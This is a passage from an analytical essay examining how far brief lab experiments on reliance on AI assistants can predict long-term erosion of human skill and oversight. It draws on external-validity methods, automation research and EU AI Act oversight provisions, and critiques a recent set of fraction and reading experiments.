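# How far short lab studies of AI reliance predict long-term loss of human oversight

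## The inference from short studies to lost oversight

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an AI system does, notices when it is wrong, and corrects it or takes over. Hospitals that use AI to read images and companies that use it to write code rely on some form of oversight, and European law will require it for many systems. The person has to know the underlying job well enough to tell a bad output from a good one, and researchers are increasingly studying whether working with AI erodes that knowledge. In much of this research, they give a group of people an AI assistant for a series of problems, take it away, and compare the group's next answers with those of people who never had it. Some of these experiments last only ten to fifteen minutes, and the people who had the assistant still do worse once it is gone.

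It is easy to go from there to a much larger conclusion. If a quarter of an hour with AI does this, then doctors, pilots and engineers who work beside it for years will become unable to supervise it. That may turn out to be true. But the experiment supplies only the starting point, a drop in performance minutes after the AI disappears, and the conclusion needs four further claims:

1. The drop outlasts the session. People who did worse just after losing the AI would still do worse the next day, or the next month.
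2. The drop grows, or at least persists, as people go on using AI.
3. The drop occurs in experts, who had mastered the skill before they began to use AI.
4. The drop damages the oversight task, which is noticing when an AI system is wrong and correcting it or taking over.

Any one of these four claims can be false while the other three are true. If a reader gives each claim a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is arbitrary, but the example shows how someone can find every claim plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. If a claim is false, only this particular argument fails. Oversight can still fail for other reasons, some unrelated to skill.

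### Two ways to be bad at parking

Reliance is using an AI system's output in place of one's own work or judgement. It is often sensible, but it becomes overreliance when the output is wrong or one's own judgement is better. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, instead uses "over-reliance" for excessive dependence in general, which concerns how much people rely on AI more than whether the AI was right. Unassisted performance, which the short experiments measure, is how well a person does a task without the AI.

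Poor unassisted performance can result from skill decay, which is a lasting fall in a skill someone had already mastered, or from missed learning, where someone never acquired the skill because a machine did the task for them. Some medical educators call missed learning "never-skilling". Suppose a man parallel-parks by hand for twenty years and then buys a car that parks itself. Five years later he rents an ordinary car and scrapes the kerb because his skill has decayed. His daughter, who learned to drive in the self-parking car, also scrapes the kerb because she never learned to park. They would get the same poor score on a test in the rental car, but he probably needs an afternoon of practice and she needs lessons.

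A third driver, who parks by hand every day, borrows the self-parking car for ten minutes. When she returns to her own car, she parks carelessly, perhaps because she has become impatient. Her score also drops, although she hasn't forgotten how to park.

Writers often use "deskilling" for both skill decay and missed learning, so evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of the other. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a *Nature* news story, applies the term to two studies. One observed experienced Polish endoscopists, whose detection of precancerous growths without AI fell after their clinics introduced it. The other gave software engineers a short coding task and then a quiz on what they had just learnt. The endoscopists' skills may have decayed, though an observational study leaves other explanations open. The engineers' quiz did not test a skill they already had, so their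 lower scores point to missed learning.

### How each step can fail

The first question is whether a drop in scores after an assistant is removed would last. Someone who loses an assistant without warning may be annoyed, may still be in the habit of waiting for an answer, or may have had less practice on that kind of problem than the comparison group. Any of these could lower a score for a few minutes and be gone by the next day. Even a brief drop could matter in an emergency, because a person who takes over from a failing system does so just when the help has stopped. But if no skill has been lost, that would be a handover problem, and its remedies, such as earlier warnings or a few minutes to get one's bearings, differ from the remedies for a workforce that has lost its skills.

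The effect could shrink or grow with continued use. It could shrink if people learn when the assistant is worth asking, or if their job still gives them enough unassisted practice to maintain the skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason to expect it to grow. Once people get used to answers that arrive in seconds, unaided work may feel more effortful by comparison, so they hand over more of it, which further shifts their sense of normal effort. This loop is plausible, but the study's sessions, at about a quarter of an hour, could not test it.

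Experts have years of practice that the usual participants lack. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with and without AI. They found that AI use impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, which a supervisor of AI-written code would want to be good at. Because the participants were new to the library, the experiment bears on whether the next generation of supervisors will learn enough, but it provides little evidence on whether current supervisors will forget what they know.

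The step in this inference that readers most often take for granted is that people who lose the skill to do a task also lose the ability to oversee it. Doing a job and checking somebody else's work on it draw on overlapping knowledge, but the overlap may be large or small. A driver who can no longer park may still see that the car is about to reverse into a bollard. In the fraction experiments that Liu and colleagues ran, the assistant had each problem's correct solution in its instructions, so participants had no planted AI errors to catch. The test afterwards measured whether they could solve fraction problems alone.

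A skill can also fade because the job has stopped needing it. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health-system executive, once worried that colleagues trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. By his account, the newer techniques had improved enough fifteen or twenty years later that surgeons could use them to treat many of those complications. This is one surgeon's memory, and the outcome depended on the technology improving in time. Still, it illustrates the difference between losing a skill and losing one that safety depends on, both of which are called "deskilling".

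Oversight can also weaken while everyone's skills stay intact. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had set its developers a target of doubling their output. Developers there submit code as pull requests, bundles of proposed changes that a colleague inspects before they enter the product. As AI-written requests increased, each reviewer handled about twice as many requests as before, and human review increasingly consisted of approval without comment. Reviewers had run out of time, so this could happen even if they could still read code as well as before. A test of their unassisted skills would therefore have missed the change in oversight. The rates at which the company reversed or later repaired changes stayed flat, so the thinner review had not produced a visible rise in faulty code.

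### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

The worry about losing human oversight is much older than chatbots. Its classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. The central irony is that automation removes the everyday practice operators need to take over successfully.

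Bainbridge argues that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to adjust a process and when. An experienced operator makes few movements and brings the output smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. An operator who has spent years watching a screen may therefore have become inexperienced again. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when it is not used often. Operators tend to be asked to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, which is when they need more skill than usual.

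In the same paper, Bainbridge describes missed learning as well as skill decay. She remarks that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. On this view, a plant can look safe for as long as its first supervisors stay in their jobs. Bainbridge argues that classroom teaching will not fill the gap, because people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works.

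The paper describes two further difficulties that involve no loss of skill. First, citing vigilance research from 1950, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. Second, operators need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has just been summoned by an alarm lacks this knowledge, however skilled they are, and must act quickly on very little information.

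Bainbridge therefore recommends letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, giving them practice on a simulator. The most successful automatic systems, which almost never need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge argues from general psychology and industrial experience, which limits the paper as evidence. It cites studies for the difference between novice and experienced operators but none for the deterioration of unused physical skills, gives no rate for that deterioration, and reports the point about later generations as a "concern". The argument also depends on long disuse, and nobody forgets how to add fractions after thirteen minutes without practice. The cause of the drop in a short experiment is therefore very unlikely to be the slow process Bainbridge described, so the experiment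 cannot confirm that process, even when both lead to worse performance.

### The inference in current writing

Liu and colleagues draw a long-term inference from their short study and also caution against it. In discussing related work, they present their results as "cognitive evidence" for gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over their societies through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without any single catastrophe. They write that sustained use risks eroding essential mental capacities and so displacing human participation over time. They are far more cautious in their limitations section, where they leave open whether the effects accumulate or shrink with prolonged daily use, and whether the impairment lasts even a few hours, since participants took the test immediately after losing access to the AI. These open questions concern the first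 two of the four claims. Most of the paper's long-range statements are conditional, and the researchers call for longer studies. They make no direct claim about professionals who supervise AI, so a reader who applies the results to those professionals is making a further inference.

Later reports of the result tend to omit the conditionals. In the trade press, The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* included in its headline the claim that such use can "measurably erode problem-solving skills." "Erode" suggests lasting damage to skills people already had, but the experiments showed only a worse score a few minutes later.

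Other authors connect short experiments to oversight more directly. Shen and Tamkin open their paper with the skills people need to supervise AI effectively. Anthropic, the AI company behind their study, introduces it by saying that humans will still need to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that AI safety research has neglected deskilling, and report finding no work on it in the proceedings of the leading AI conferences they searched. That neglect is a good reason to study the risk, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

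Tsipursky (2026) argues in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that a claim of lasting harm needs stronger proof, with evidence of how people manage once the AI is gone, including whether they can spot a mistake in a convincing AI answer. Evidence about spotting mistakes is harder to get, and it is the evidence that concerns oversight.

### What the law expects of a human overseer

The question has a legal side because the European Union has written human oversight into its AI Act. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, among them many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a form that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

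- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it, with a view to detecting anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

This is close to a statutory description of the oversight task, but it does not yet bind anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those just named, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety legislation in Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

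Article 14 mostly governs how providers design and supply the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the duty concerning skill, which requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Neither article sets a test for that competence or tells deployers to check it again after the overseer has worked with the system for some years. If skill decay is real and affects the oversight task, a person could meet the requirement when appointed and later fall short without anyone noticing.

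## When laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory

The most direct way to test whether working with AI weakens oversight would be to give an AI system to half the hospitals in a country for ten years, withhold it from the rest, and count the errors that each group of doctors catches. Nobody is likely to run that experiment, and its AI systems would be long out of use by the time the results came in. Researchers therefore use analog models, which are simplified laboratory situations for studying a real process that is too slow, expensive or dangerous to observe directly. Anyone who cites a fifteen-minute experiment as a warning about whole careers is using it as an analog model, even if the experimenters didn't intend it as one.

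The external validity of such a result is the degree to which it holds for other people, tasks, settings and lengths of time. Other fields have faced this problem for decades. Pharmacologists test antidepressants on rats, and economists have studied bribery with Canadian students. They have developed some ways to judge such experimental models, and psychologists have counted how often laboratory results hold outside the laboratory.

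### What has to carry over

Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, use two voting experiments to illustrate the difficulty of generalizing from the laboratory to the field. In a laboratory study by Großer and Schram (2010), undergraduates voted in a mock election for money, and the researchers recorded their votes about ninety seconds after the intervention. In a field study by Gerber (2004), registered voters received post from a real candidate, and interviewers asked them days later whether they had voted and for whom. Applying the laboratory result to real elections assumes that it still holds when the people, treatment, outcome and setting all change. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) name these four dimensions when they ask whether an effect "holds over variations in persons, settings, treatments, or outcomes".

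Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, add time and mechanism, the process by which the treatment produces the outcome.

The four claims that lead from short experiments to lost oversight involve changes in time, people and outcome. The treatment also changes, because years of daily use involve far more exposure to AI than a short experiment. The setting changes too, since a professional has colleagues, deadlines and somebody who gets hurt if the work is bad. Any of these could make the effect larger or smaller.

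A short treatment can have a lasting effect. Broockman and Kalla (2016) sent canvassers to front doors in Miami-Dade County, Florida, for a single conversation of about ten minutes. Four rounds of follow-up surveys of the same people showed that the conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people and that the reduction was still there three months later. An experiment's short length is therefore no evidence that its effect fades quickly, and researchers have to measure how long the effect lasts.

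Time also matters because the subject of a study may change. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, calls this a problem of "temporal validity" and argues that findings about a fast-changing subject can become a large source of error as they age. An experiment with one chatbot may poorly predict how people will oversee a system five years newer that makes fewer and different mistakes. Findley and colleagues point out that nobody can verify an inference about the future at the time of the study.

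It also matters whether someone needs only the direction of an effect to hold outside the laboratory or its size as well. Direction is enough for a theory that predicts only that one thing lowers another. A hospital deciding whether to pay for regular practice without AI also needs the size, because direction alone doesn't distinguish a one-point fall in error detection from a thirty-point fall. Much of the writing on deskilling relies on size, which is harder to carry over than direction.

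Social scientists rarely discuss in detail whether their findings hold outside the study. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 randomly sampled articles from twelve journals and found that roughly 65 per cent mentioned external validity in some way, but very few contained a dedicated discussion of it.

### Rats, reserpine and three kinds of validity

Research on depression has some of the most explicit rules for judging an analog model. Willner (1984), in *The validity of animal models of depression*, reviewed eighteen procedures that researchers were using on animals, and judged them by three standards:

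- Predictive validity is the success of the predictions that people make from the model. Treatments that help depressed patients should work in the animals, useless ones should not, and drugs that are potent in patients should be potent in the animals.
- Face validity is resemblance. The animal's condition should look like depression in several respects, and should not show features that doctors never see in patients. The timing should match as well, so an antidepressant should work only after repeated doses, or work better after them.
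- Construct validity concerns the theory behind the model. Researchers should be able to say what the animal's behaviour means, and show that it corresponds to a feature of depression that really is connected to the illness.

An animal model of depression can have some predictive validity without face validity. Some rats kill mice, and many antidepressants stop them. Killing mice doesn't resemble depression, so a test based on it has no face validity. Willner still rates its predictive validity as moderate, though he counts against it that stimulants and some antihistamines also stop the killing.

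The oldest of the eighteen models did worse, and Willner rejected it. It uses reserpine, a drug that leaves animals immobile and cold, with drooping eyelids. Antidepressants given beforehand reverse some of these signs. The model appeared to resemble depression because doctors believed that reserpine made patients depressed. Willner cites an argument that true depression may have followed in as few as 5 per cent of cases, usually in people with a history of it. When treated animals came out of their stupor, they sniffed continuously and walked forward for hours. The test also missed some newer antidepressants and gave positive results for LSD.

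He also rejected a model in which antidepressants strengthen the effects of amphetamine, because the result, though repeatable, had nothing to do with mood. Most antidepressants do strengthen those effects, but apparently by slowing the liver's breakdown of amphetamine, so that more of it reaches the brain.

If scores drop in an experiment on AI reliance because participants are briefly irritated when they lose the AI, an experimenter could reproduce the drop many times without learning anything about the slow loss of professional skill. The experiment has some face validity, because people lose the AI and do worse. Its timing is less realistic, because the effect appears within minutes, while the decay that Bainbridge described requires long disuse.

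Belzung and Lemoine's *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders* has since proposed replacing the three standards with five. The additions include "pathogenic validity", which concerns how the condition comes about, and "mechanistic validity". Both are about causes, and outward resemblance can easily hide a difference in causes.

### What an artificial experiment can establish

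Mook (1983) makes a respectable case in *In Defense of External Invalidity* that many experimenters never intended to generalise to daily life, so critics who complain about unrepresentative volunteers or strange settings have misread the purpose. An experimenter may want to test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or to find out whether something can happen at all, even if it rarely does. Artificiality sometimes makes a result more impressive, because an effect that appears under conditions that ought to prevent it must be fairly strong.

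Mook's defence works well for the short AI experiments. If a theory holds that a few minutes with an assistant cannot affect what people do next, one sound experiment with a drop in scores refutes it, even if the participants were not surgeons. But the defence doesn't support predictions about surgeons, because showing that an effect can happen doesn't show that it will happen to them or how large it will be.

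In *External validity is more than skin deep*, a reply to objections against laboratory research on aggression, Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982) argue that whether findings generalise depends more on the meaning participants give to the setting and their own actions than on how closely the setting resembles ordinary life. For example, volunteers who do a plain task on a laptop and feel responsible for getting it right might be a better model of radiologists than volunteers who sit in white coats in front of hospital monitors but regard the session as a game.

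A person who does arithmetic online for a small fixed fee may sensibly give up on a hard question to finish sooner. A doctor who gives up on a hard scan has different reasons, although an observer could record both as "stopped trying". A change that makes one act more common might therefore not affect the other. Berkowitz and Donnerstein add that whether a laboratory result generalises is an empirical question, so an argument that two acts share a meaning is a reason to expect the result elsewhere, but researchers still have to test whether it occurs there.

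Showing that a laboratory finding holds outside the laboratory runs into a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To justify carrying a result from a model to a target, researchers have to know that the same mechanism operates in both. But if they knew the target's mechanism well enough to be sure of that, they would already know how the target responds and wouldn't need the model. A short experiment on AI reliance is a good guide to twenty-year careers if the process that lowers scores in the session also weakens professionals' oversight over time. Checking this requires studying what weakens professionals' oversight, and researchers who have done that hardly need the short experiment.

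Steel thinks researchers can solve this problem without comparing the model and the target in every respect. If they understand the mechanism in the model, they can list the stages at which the target is likely to differ and check only those. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer far more readily in rats than in mice. To learn which animal is the better guide to humans, toxicologists can compare how the three species process the poison, without feeding it to people. A similar partial comparison seems possible for AI reliance. To test the loop that Liu and colleagues proposed, researchers could check whether professionals who have used AI for a year hand over more of the hard cases to it than they did at the start. They could do this well before any decline in skill was observable. If the professionals don't hand over more, the loop is probably not operating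 in them, but if they do, researchers would still need to check the later stages.

### Reweighting a result for different people

There is a formula for differences between groups of people. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that writers on the subject mostly list "threats", or things that might go wrong, and seldom state the assumptions under which a result would hold elsewhere. They write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Pearl and Bareinboim instead write the assumptions down and derive what follows.

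Their simplest case is a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the trial has measured the effect separately for each age group, and if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, one can take the age-specific results from Los Angeles and average them using New York's mix of ages:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

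Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome, and z is the characteristic that differs, such as age. do(x) means that an experimenter assigns the treatment, rather than people choosing it themselves. The star marks the new population. On the right, the first factor comes from the experiment, and the second is each group's share of the new population, which can be measured without an experiment.

Let z be expertise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experiment has 900 novices and 100 experts. Half of each group uses an AI assistant for a while, and then everyone takes a test without it. In the profession the result is supposed to apply to, 90 per cent of people are experts.

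| Group | Pass rate, no earlier AI use | Pass rate after AI use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| Experts | 90% | 88% | −2 points |
| Whole experiment (90% novices) | 72% | 53.8% | −18.2 points |
| Profession (90% experts) | 88% | 84.2% | −3.8 points |

The last line is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 88 = 84.2 per cent, compared with 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 90 = 88 per cent. The overall effect has shrunk from 18 points to about 4, although nothing about the individuals has changed. With other invented numbers, it could have grown.

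The estimate for the profession is also much less certain than the estimate for the experiment, because nine-tenths of its weight comes from 100 experts. The usual 95 per cent interval around −3.8 runs from a drop of about 15 points to a gain of about 7. So a study that includes a few experts for balance may still provide almost no evidence about how experts respond.

If the experiment included no experts, the formula cannot estimate the effect in the profession. That effect is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × e, where e is the unmeasured effect on experts. If e is zero, the profession loses 2 points. If experts respond exactly as novices do, it loses 20. If experts find the AI's answers a useful refresher and gain 5 points, the profession gains 2.5. No statistical adjustment can narrow this range, because the data contain no information about e, so any estimate for the profession depends on the value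 assumed for e.

Including people called "experts" in the sample may not be enough either. Pearl and Bareinboim consider a variation in which the trial recorded language skill instead of age. Skill tracks age but doesn't itself affect the outcome. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same score will differ in age and respond differently, so reweighting by skill gives the wrong answer. An experimenter who sorts participants by a pre-test runs the same risk. A bright student and a doctor with twenty years of practice may get the same mark, but how a person responds to AI may depend on those years of practice.

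### When a quick measurement stands in for the real outcome

Reweighting deals with a change of people but not a change of outcome. Medicine has had painful experience with the second problem. Doctors often can't wait for the outcome they care about, such as death or a heart attack, so they use a surrogate outcome, a quick measurement that stands in for it, such as cholesterol.

In the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors who had frequent extra beats from the heart's lower chambers were more likely to die. They also had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed to follow that these drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by taking patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed and randomly assigning them to continue with a drug or take a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide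 and flecainide, in 1991. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they had suppressed the extra beats, the surrogate measure, in every patient in the comparison.

A surrogate can fail like this even when it predicts the real outcome well among untreated people. The extra beats may have been more a sign of a damaged heart than a cause of death, in which case removing them would leave the damage. The drugs could also affect survival in ways unrelated to the extra beats. Pearl and Bareinboim analyse such a case, in which a drug acts on the disease both directly and through the surrogate, and show that the simple reweighting formula is wrong there. The correct formula still requires at least one slow experiment that measured the real outcome alongside the surrogate.

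In research on AI reliance, a test of unassisted performance a few minutes after the assistant is removed can serve as a surrogate for both performance years later and performance on the oversight task. The second substitution has the same structure as the drug example, since AI use could affect oversight through the person's skill and also by other routes. Someone who works with a system every day may become worse at the job but learn where the system tends to go wrong, in which case the test score would exaggerate the damage to oversight. Someone else may keep all their skill but stop checking the system's output, and the score would miss that damage.

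Pearl and Bareinboim mention a further problem, which arises after a surrogate succeeds. Once people accept a measurement as a stand-in for the real outcome, they look for ways to change it directly, and its relation to that outcome may then change. If hospitals began to certify overseers by a short test without AI, staff would practise for the test and their scores would rise, but nobody would know whether the scores still predicted the quality of oversight as well as before.

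### The record in psychology

Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) compared laboratory and field results on 38 topics in psychology. For each topic, a meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies, gave an average effect in each setting. The laboratory and field effects had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation and 0 none. They concluded that laboratory research in psychology had produced "truth, not triviality".

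According to Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, researchers often cited this result as general reassurance, to suggest that their own new laboratory findings were likely to generalise. Mitchell repeated the analysis with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. Some of these were not strictly between laboratory and field, but between less and more realistic conditions, such as imagined and real offences in studies of forgiveness. After he excluded one extreme pair, the overall correlation was 0.71, almost the same as before. With that pair included, it was 0.64.

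The results varied a great deal around the average. Mitchell measured each effect on a scale from −1 to 1, calling those up to 0.20 in either direction small and those above 0.40 large.

| Laboratory effects | Number of pairs | Correlation with field effects | Changed direction in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and organisational psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 2.8% |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 26.3% |
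| All small effects | 112 | 0.47 | 22.7% |
| All medium effects | 66 | 0.56 | 6.1% |
| All large effects | 38 | 0.83 | 2.6% |

Of 215 laboratory effects, 30 (14 per cent) changed direction in the field. In the ingratiation studies from Anderson and colleagues' earlier collection, for example, flattering people improved their evaluations by 0.38 standard deviations in university laboratories, but the effect in the field was −0.07. Sex differences in helping also reversed outside the laboratory.

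Without industrial and organisational psychology, the study of people at work, Mitchell's overall correlation falls to 0.55. He isn't sure why that field does so well, but suggests, among other explanations, that its researchers take more care over external validity because they have long distrusted laboratory studies. In *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?*, Fradera (2012) tells occupational psychologists that the result is reassuring for their field, but warns them against treating it as grounds for confidence in any particular laboratory effect.

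### Why a high correlation does not vouch for a new effect

Fradera's warning holds for several reasons. The simplest is that laboratory and field effects can match on average while individual pairs differ widely. In Mitchell's data, both averaged 0.17, but the differences between paired effects had a standard deviation of 0.18. If those differences follow a bell curve and are about as large for small effects as for big ones, then for a laboratory effect of 0.17, the field effect will lie between roughly −0.02 and 0.34 about two-thirds of the time, which is anywhere from no effect to double the laboratory effect. The correlation across topics can still be high, because it mostly reflects that topics with big effects in one setting tend to have big effects in the other.

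Correlation is also unaffected by a change of scale. If every field effect were exactly half its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would still be 1. Some pairs in the 1999 collection are close to that ratio. Social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group, had an effect of 0.47 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.25 in the field. For violent media and aggression, the figures were 0.87 and 0.42.

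Baumeister (2020) argues in *Do Effect Sizes in Psychology Laboratory Experiments Mean Anything in Reality?* that the laboratory is excellent for testing whether a cause has an effect but mostly useless for predicting how large the effect is outside it. He thinks laboratory effects are often artificially large because experimenters screen out other influences. Mitchell's averages show no general inflation, since the mean difference between the settings was only 0.01, but they support Baumeister's point that the size of any one effect is hard to predict.

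An effect enters these collections only if it has been studied enough for a meta-analysis, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that such effects would usually come from successful lines of research. Pooling studies also evens out the quirks of single experiments. A new finding from one laboratory has been neither selected nor pooled in this way, so the record of established findings probably overstates the chance that it will hold outside the laboratory.

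Applying the record to AI reliance also requires choosing which part of it is relevant. Mitchell reports a correlation of 0.92 for 14 comparisons on personnel management, selection and training, 0.71 for seven in education, and 0.61 for five in human experimental psychology. An experiment in which people practise a task with an AI assistant could reasonably belong to any of these groups. With so few pairs in each group, a single pair could change the correlation substantially. Even in social psychology, which has about 80 pairs, putting back the single extreme pair lowers the correlation from 0.53 to 0.29.

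Even the best of these figures would not address most of the oversight argument. Mitchell sorted studies by where they took place, so his data can offer some reassurance about moving from the laboratory to other settings. They were not designed to test whether an effect seen after ten minutes is still present after a year, or whether an effect on novices appears in experts.

### Levitt and List against Camerer

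Coppock and Green recount a similar dispute among economists. Levitt and List (2007) doubted that laboratory results generalise, because participants are disproportionately Western undergraduates, they know that an experimenter is watching, the stakes are small, and the abstract choices they face leave out the moral considerations of real ones. Levitt and List argued that economic theory predicts different behaviour under such conditions, so one should expect differences unless there is reason to think otherwise. In reply, Colin Camerer reviewed six close comparisons of laboratory and field studies, along with looser ones, and found general agreement. He saw no replicated evidence that laboratory data in economics fail to match the central features of field data.

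The two sides partly used different tests. Camerer accepted a matching direction as agreement in one comparison, similar coefficients in another and a modest correlation in a third. Coppock and Green tried to settle the matter by applying one measure to every comparison. From about 80 articles, they kept 12 in which researchers had explicitly paired a laboratory experiment with a field experiment, and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the laboratory and field effects. A rank correlation compares only the order of the effects, from smallest to largest, so the outcomes don't need to share a unit. In one pair, for example, the laboratory outcome was the number of computer mazes people solved and the field outcome was running speed in a playground race.

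On the published evidence, this supports Camerer. Coppock and Green are still wary, because researchers decide which comparisons to make and which to report. In their hypothetical set of eight laboratory and field pairs, the correlation is only 0.14, but it rises to 0.76 if researchers leave two of the pairs unpublished.

Coppock and Green's other reservation, which matters more for AI, is that they found no case in which researchers had systematically varied one feature of an experiment, such as the participants or the outcome, while keeping the rest the same. When a laboratory result and a field result agree, the people, treatments and outcomes usually differ along with the setting, so the agreement may be what they call "a happy accident". For example, a fall in fraction scores after a quarter of an hour and a fall in a clinic's detection rate after several months could easily have different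 causes.

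## Experiments lasting minutes

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading, with 1,222 people in the United States. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and randomly assigned each one to work with or without an AI assistant. Random assignment makes the results stronger evidence of cause and effect than most evidence on deskilling. If the same kinds of people stayed in both groups, the assistant caused any difference between the groups at the end, although it is harder to work out what that difference consists of.

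### GPT-5 in a sidebar

In the first experiment, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, from 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step ones such as ((1/2 + 1/3) × 3/4) ÷ 2/5. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get a correct answer by typing "answer?". After the twelfth problem the sidebar disappeared without warning, and both groups had three more problems to solve alone. The AI group knew from the instructions that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. Participants could skip any problem, and those who answered wrongly saw the correct solution. Participants earned $2.60 for about 13 minutes, and the researchers told them their score would not affect their pay.

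The second experiment had more people, 11 practice problems, and a pretest of three problems that everyone took unaided. The third used reading questions based on practice material for the SAT, an American university admissions test. Each question presented two short texts that disagreed, for instance about whether esports are sports, and asked how one writer would respond to the other. Participants answered one question as a pretest, five for practice and three as the final test.

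The AI group solved more of the fraction problems than the control group while it had access to the assistant. The table shows the results for the three final problems, when the assistant was no longer available.

| | First fraction experiment | Second fraction experiment | Reading experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 354 | 667 | 201 |
| People analysed | 307 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, AI group | 57% | 71% | 76% |
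| Solved, control group | 73% | 77% | 89% |
| Difference in standard deviations (95% interval) | −0.42 (−0.66 to −0.19) | −0.19 (−0.36 to −0.03) | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) |
| Skipped, AI group | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, control group | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| Difference in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.25 (0.02 to 0.48) | 0.10 (−0.07 to 0.26) | 0.42 (0.11 to 0.72) |

The AI group solved fewer problems in all three experiments, which makes a fluke unlikely, but the gap varied a good deal. In the second fraction experiment, the largest of the three, the AI group left one extra problem unsolved for every five or six people.

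Liu and colleagues put reduced persistence in their title, but their evidence for it, the skip rates, is less consistent. In the largest experiment, the difference in skipping was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that variation in how people used the AI may have diluted the difference, which is possible. In the reading experiment, the difference was clear, but it amounted to about 20 skipped questions among 85 people, compared with two or three among 83. Answers given in under five seconds also counted as skips, because nobody could have read the texts that fast.

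### A quarter of the control group goes missing

The first fraction experiment has a flaw that Liu and colleagues point out themselves. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group (25 per cent) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3 per cent). The researchers then compared the two groups, even though the control group had lost its weakest members and the AI group still had most of its own.

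By a rough calculation, this could account for much or all of the gap. If the AI group contained the same share of people who would have failed the checks without help, about 42 of the 185 who stayed in should have been excluded. If those 42 solved a quarter of the test problems, removing them would raise the AI group's score from 57 to about 66 per cent and shrink the gap from 16 points to about 7. If they solved none, the gap would disappear.

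The second fraction experiment fixed this flaw by giving everyone a pretest before they learned which group they were in, and dropping those who solved none of its three problems. This excluded almost equal shares of the two groups, 11.7 per cent of the AI group and 12.9 per cent of the control group. The gap in this experiment was 6 points, though other details had changed as well, so the bad exclusion rule may not account for the whole difference between the two experiments. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap, 78 per cent against 85, among those who had solved all three pretest problems, about 140 people in each group. The 6-point figure is therefore the one to trust for fractions.

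### Practice, effort and disruption

A 6-point gap could still arise in several ways, most obviously through practice. Before the test, the control group had worked through 11 problems by hand (12 in the first experiment), seeing the solution whenever they got one wrong. Most of the AI group had asked for the answers instead. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people get better at them with practice, so one would expect the control group to have improved.

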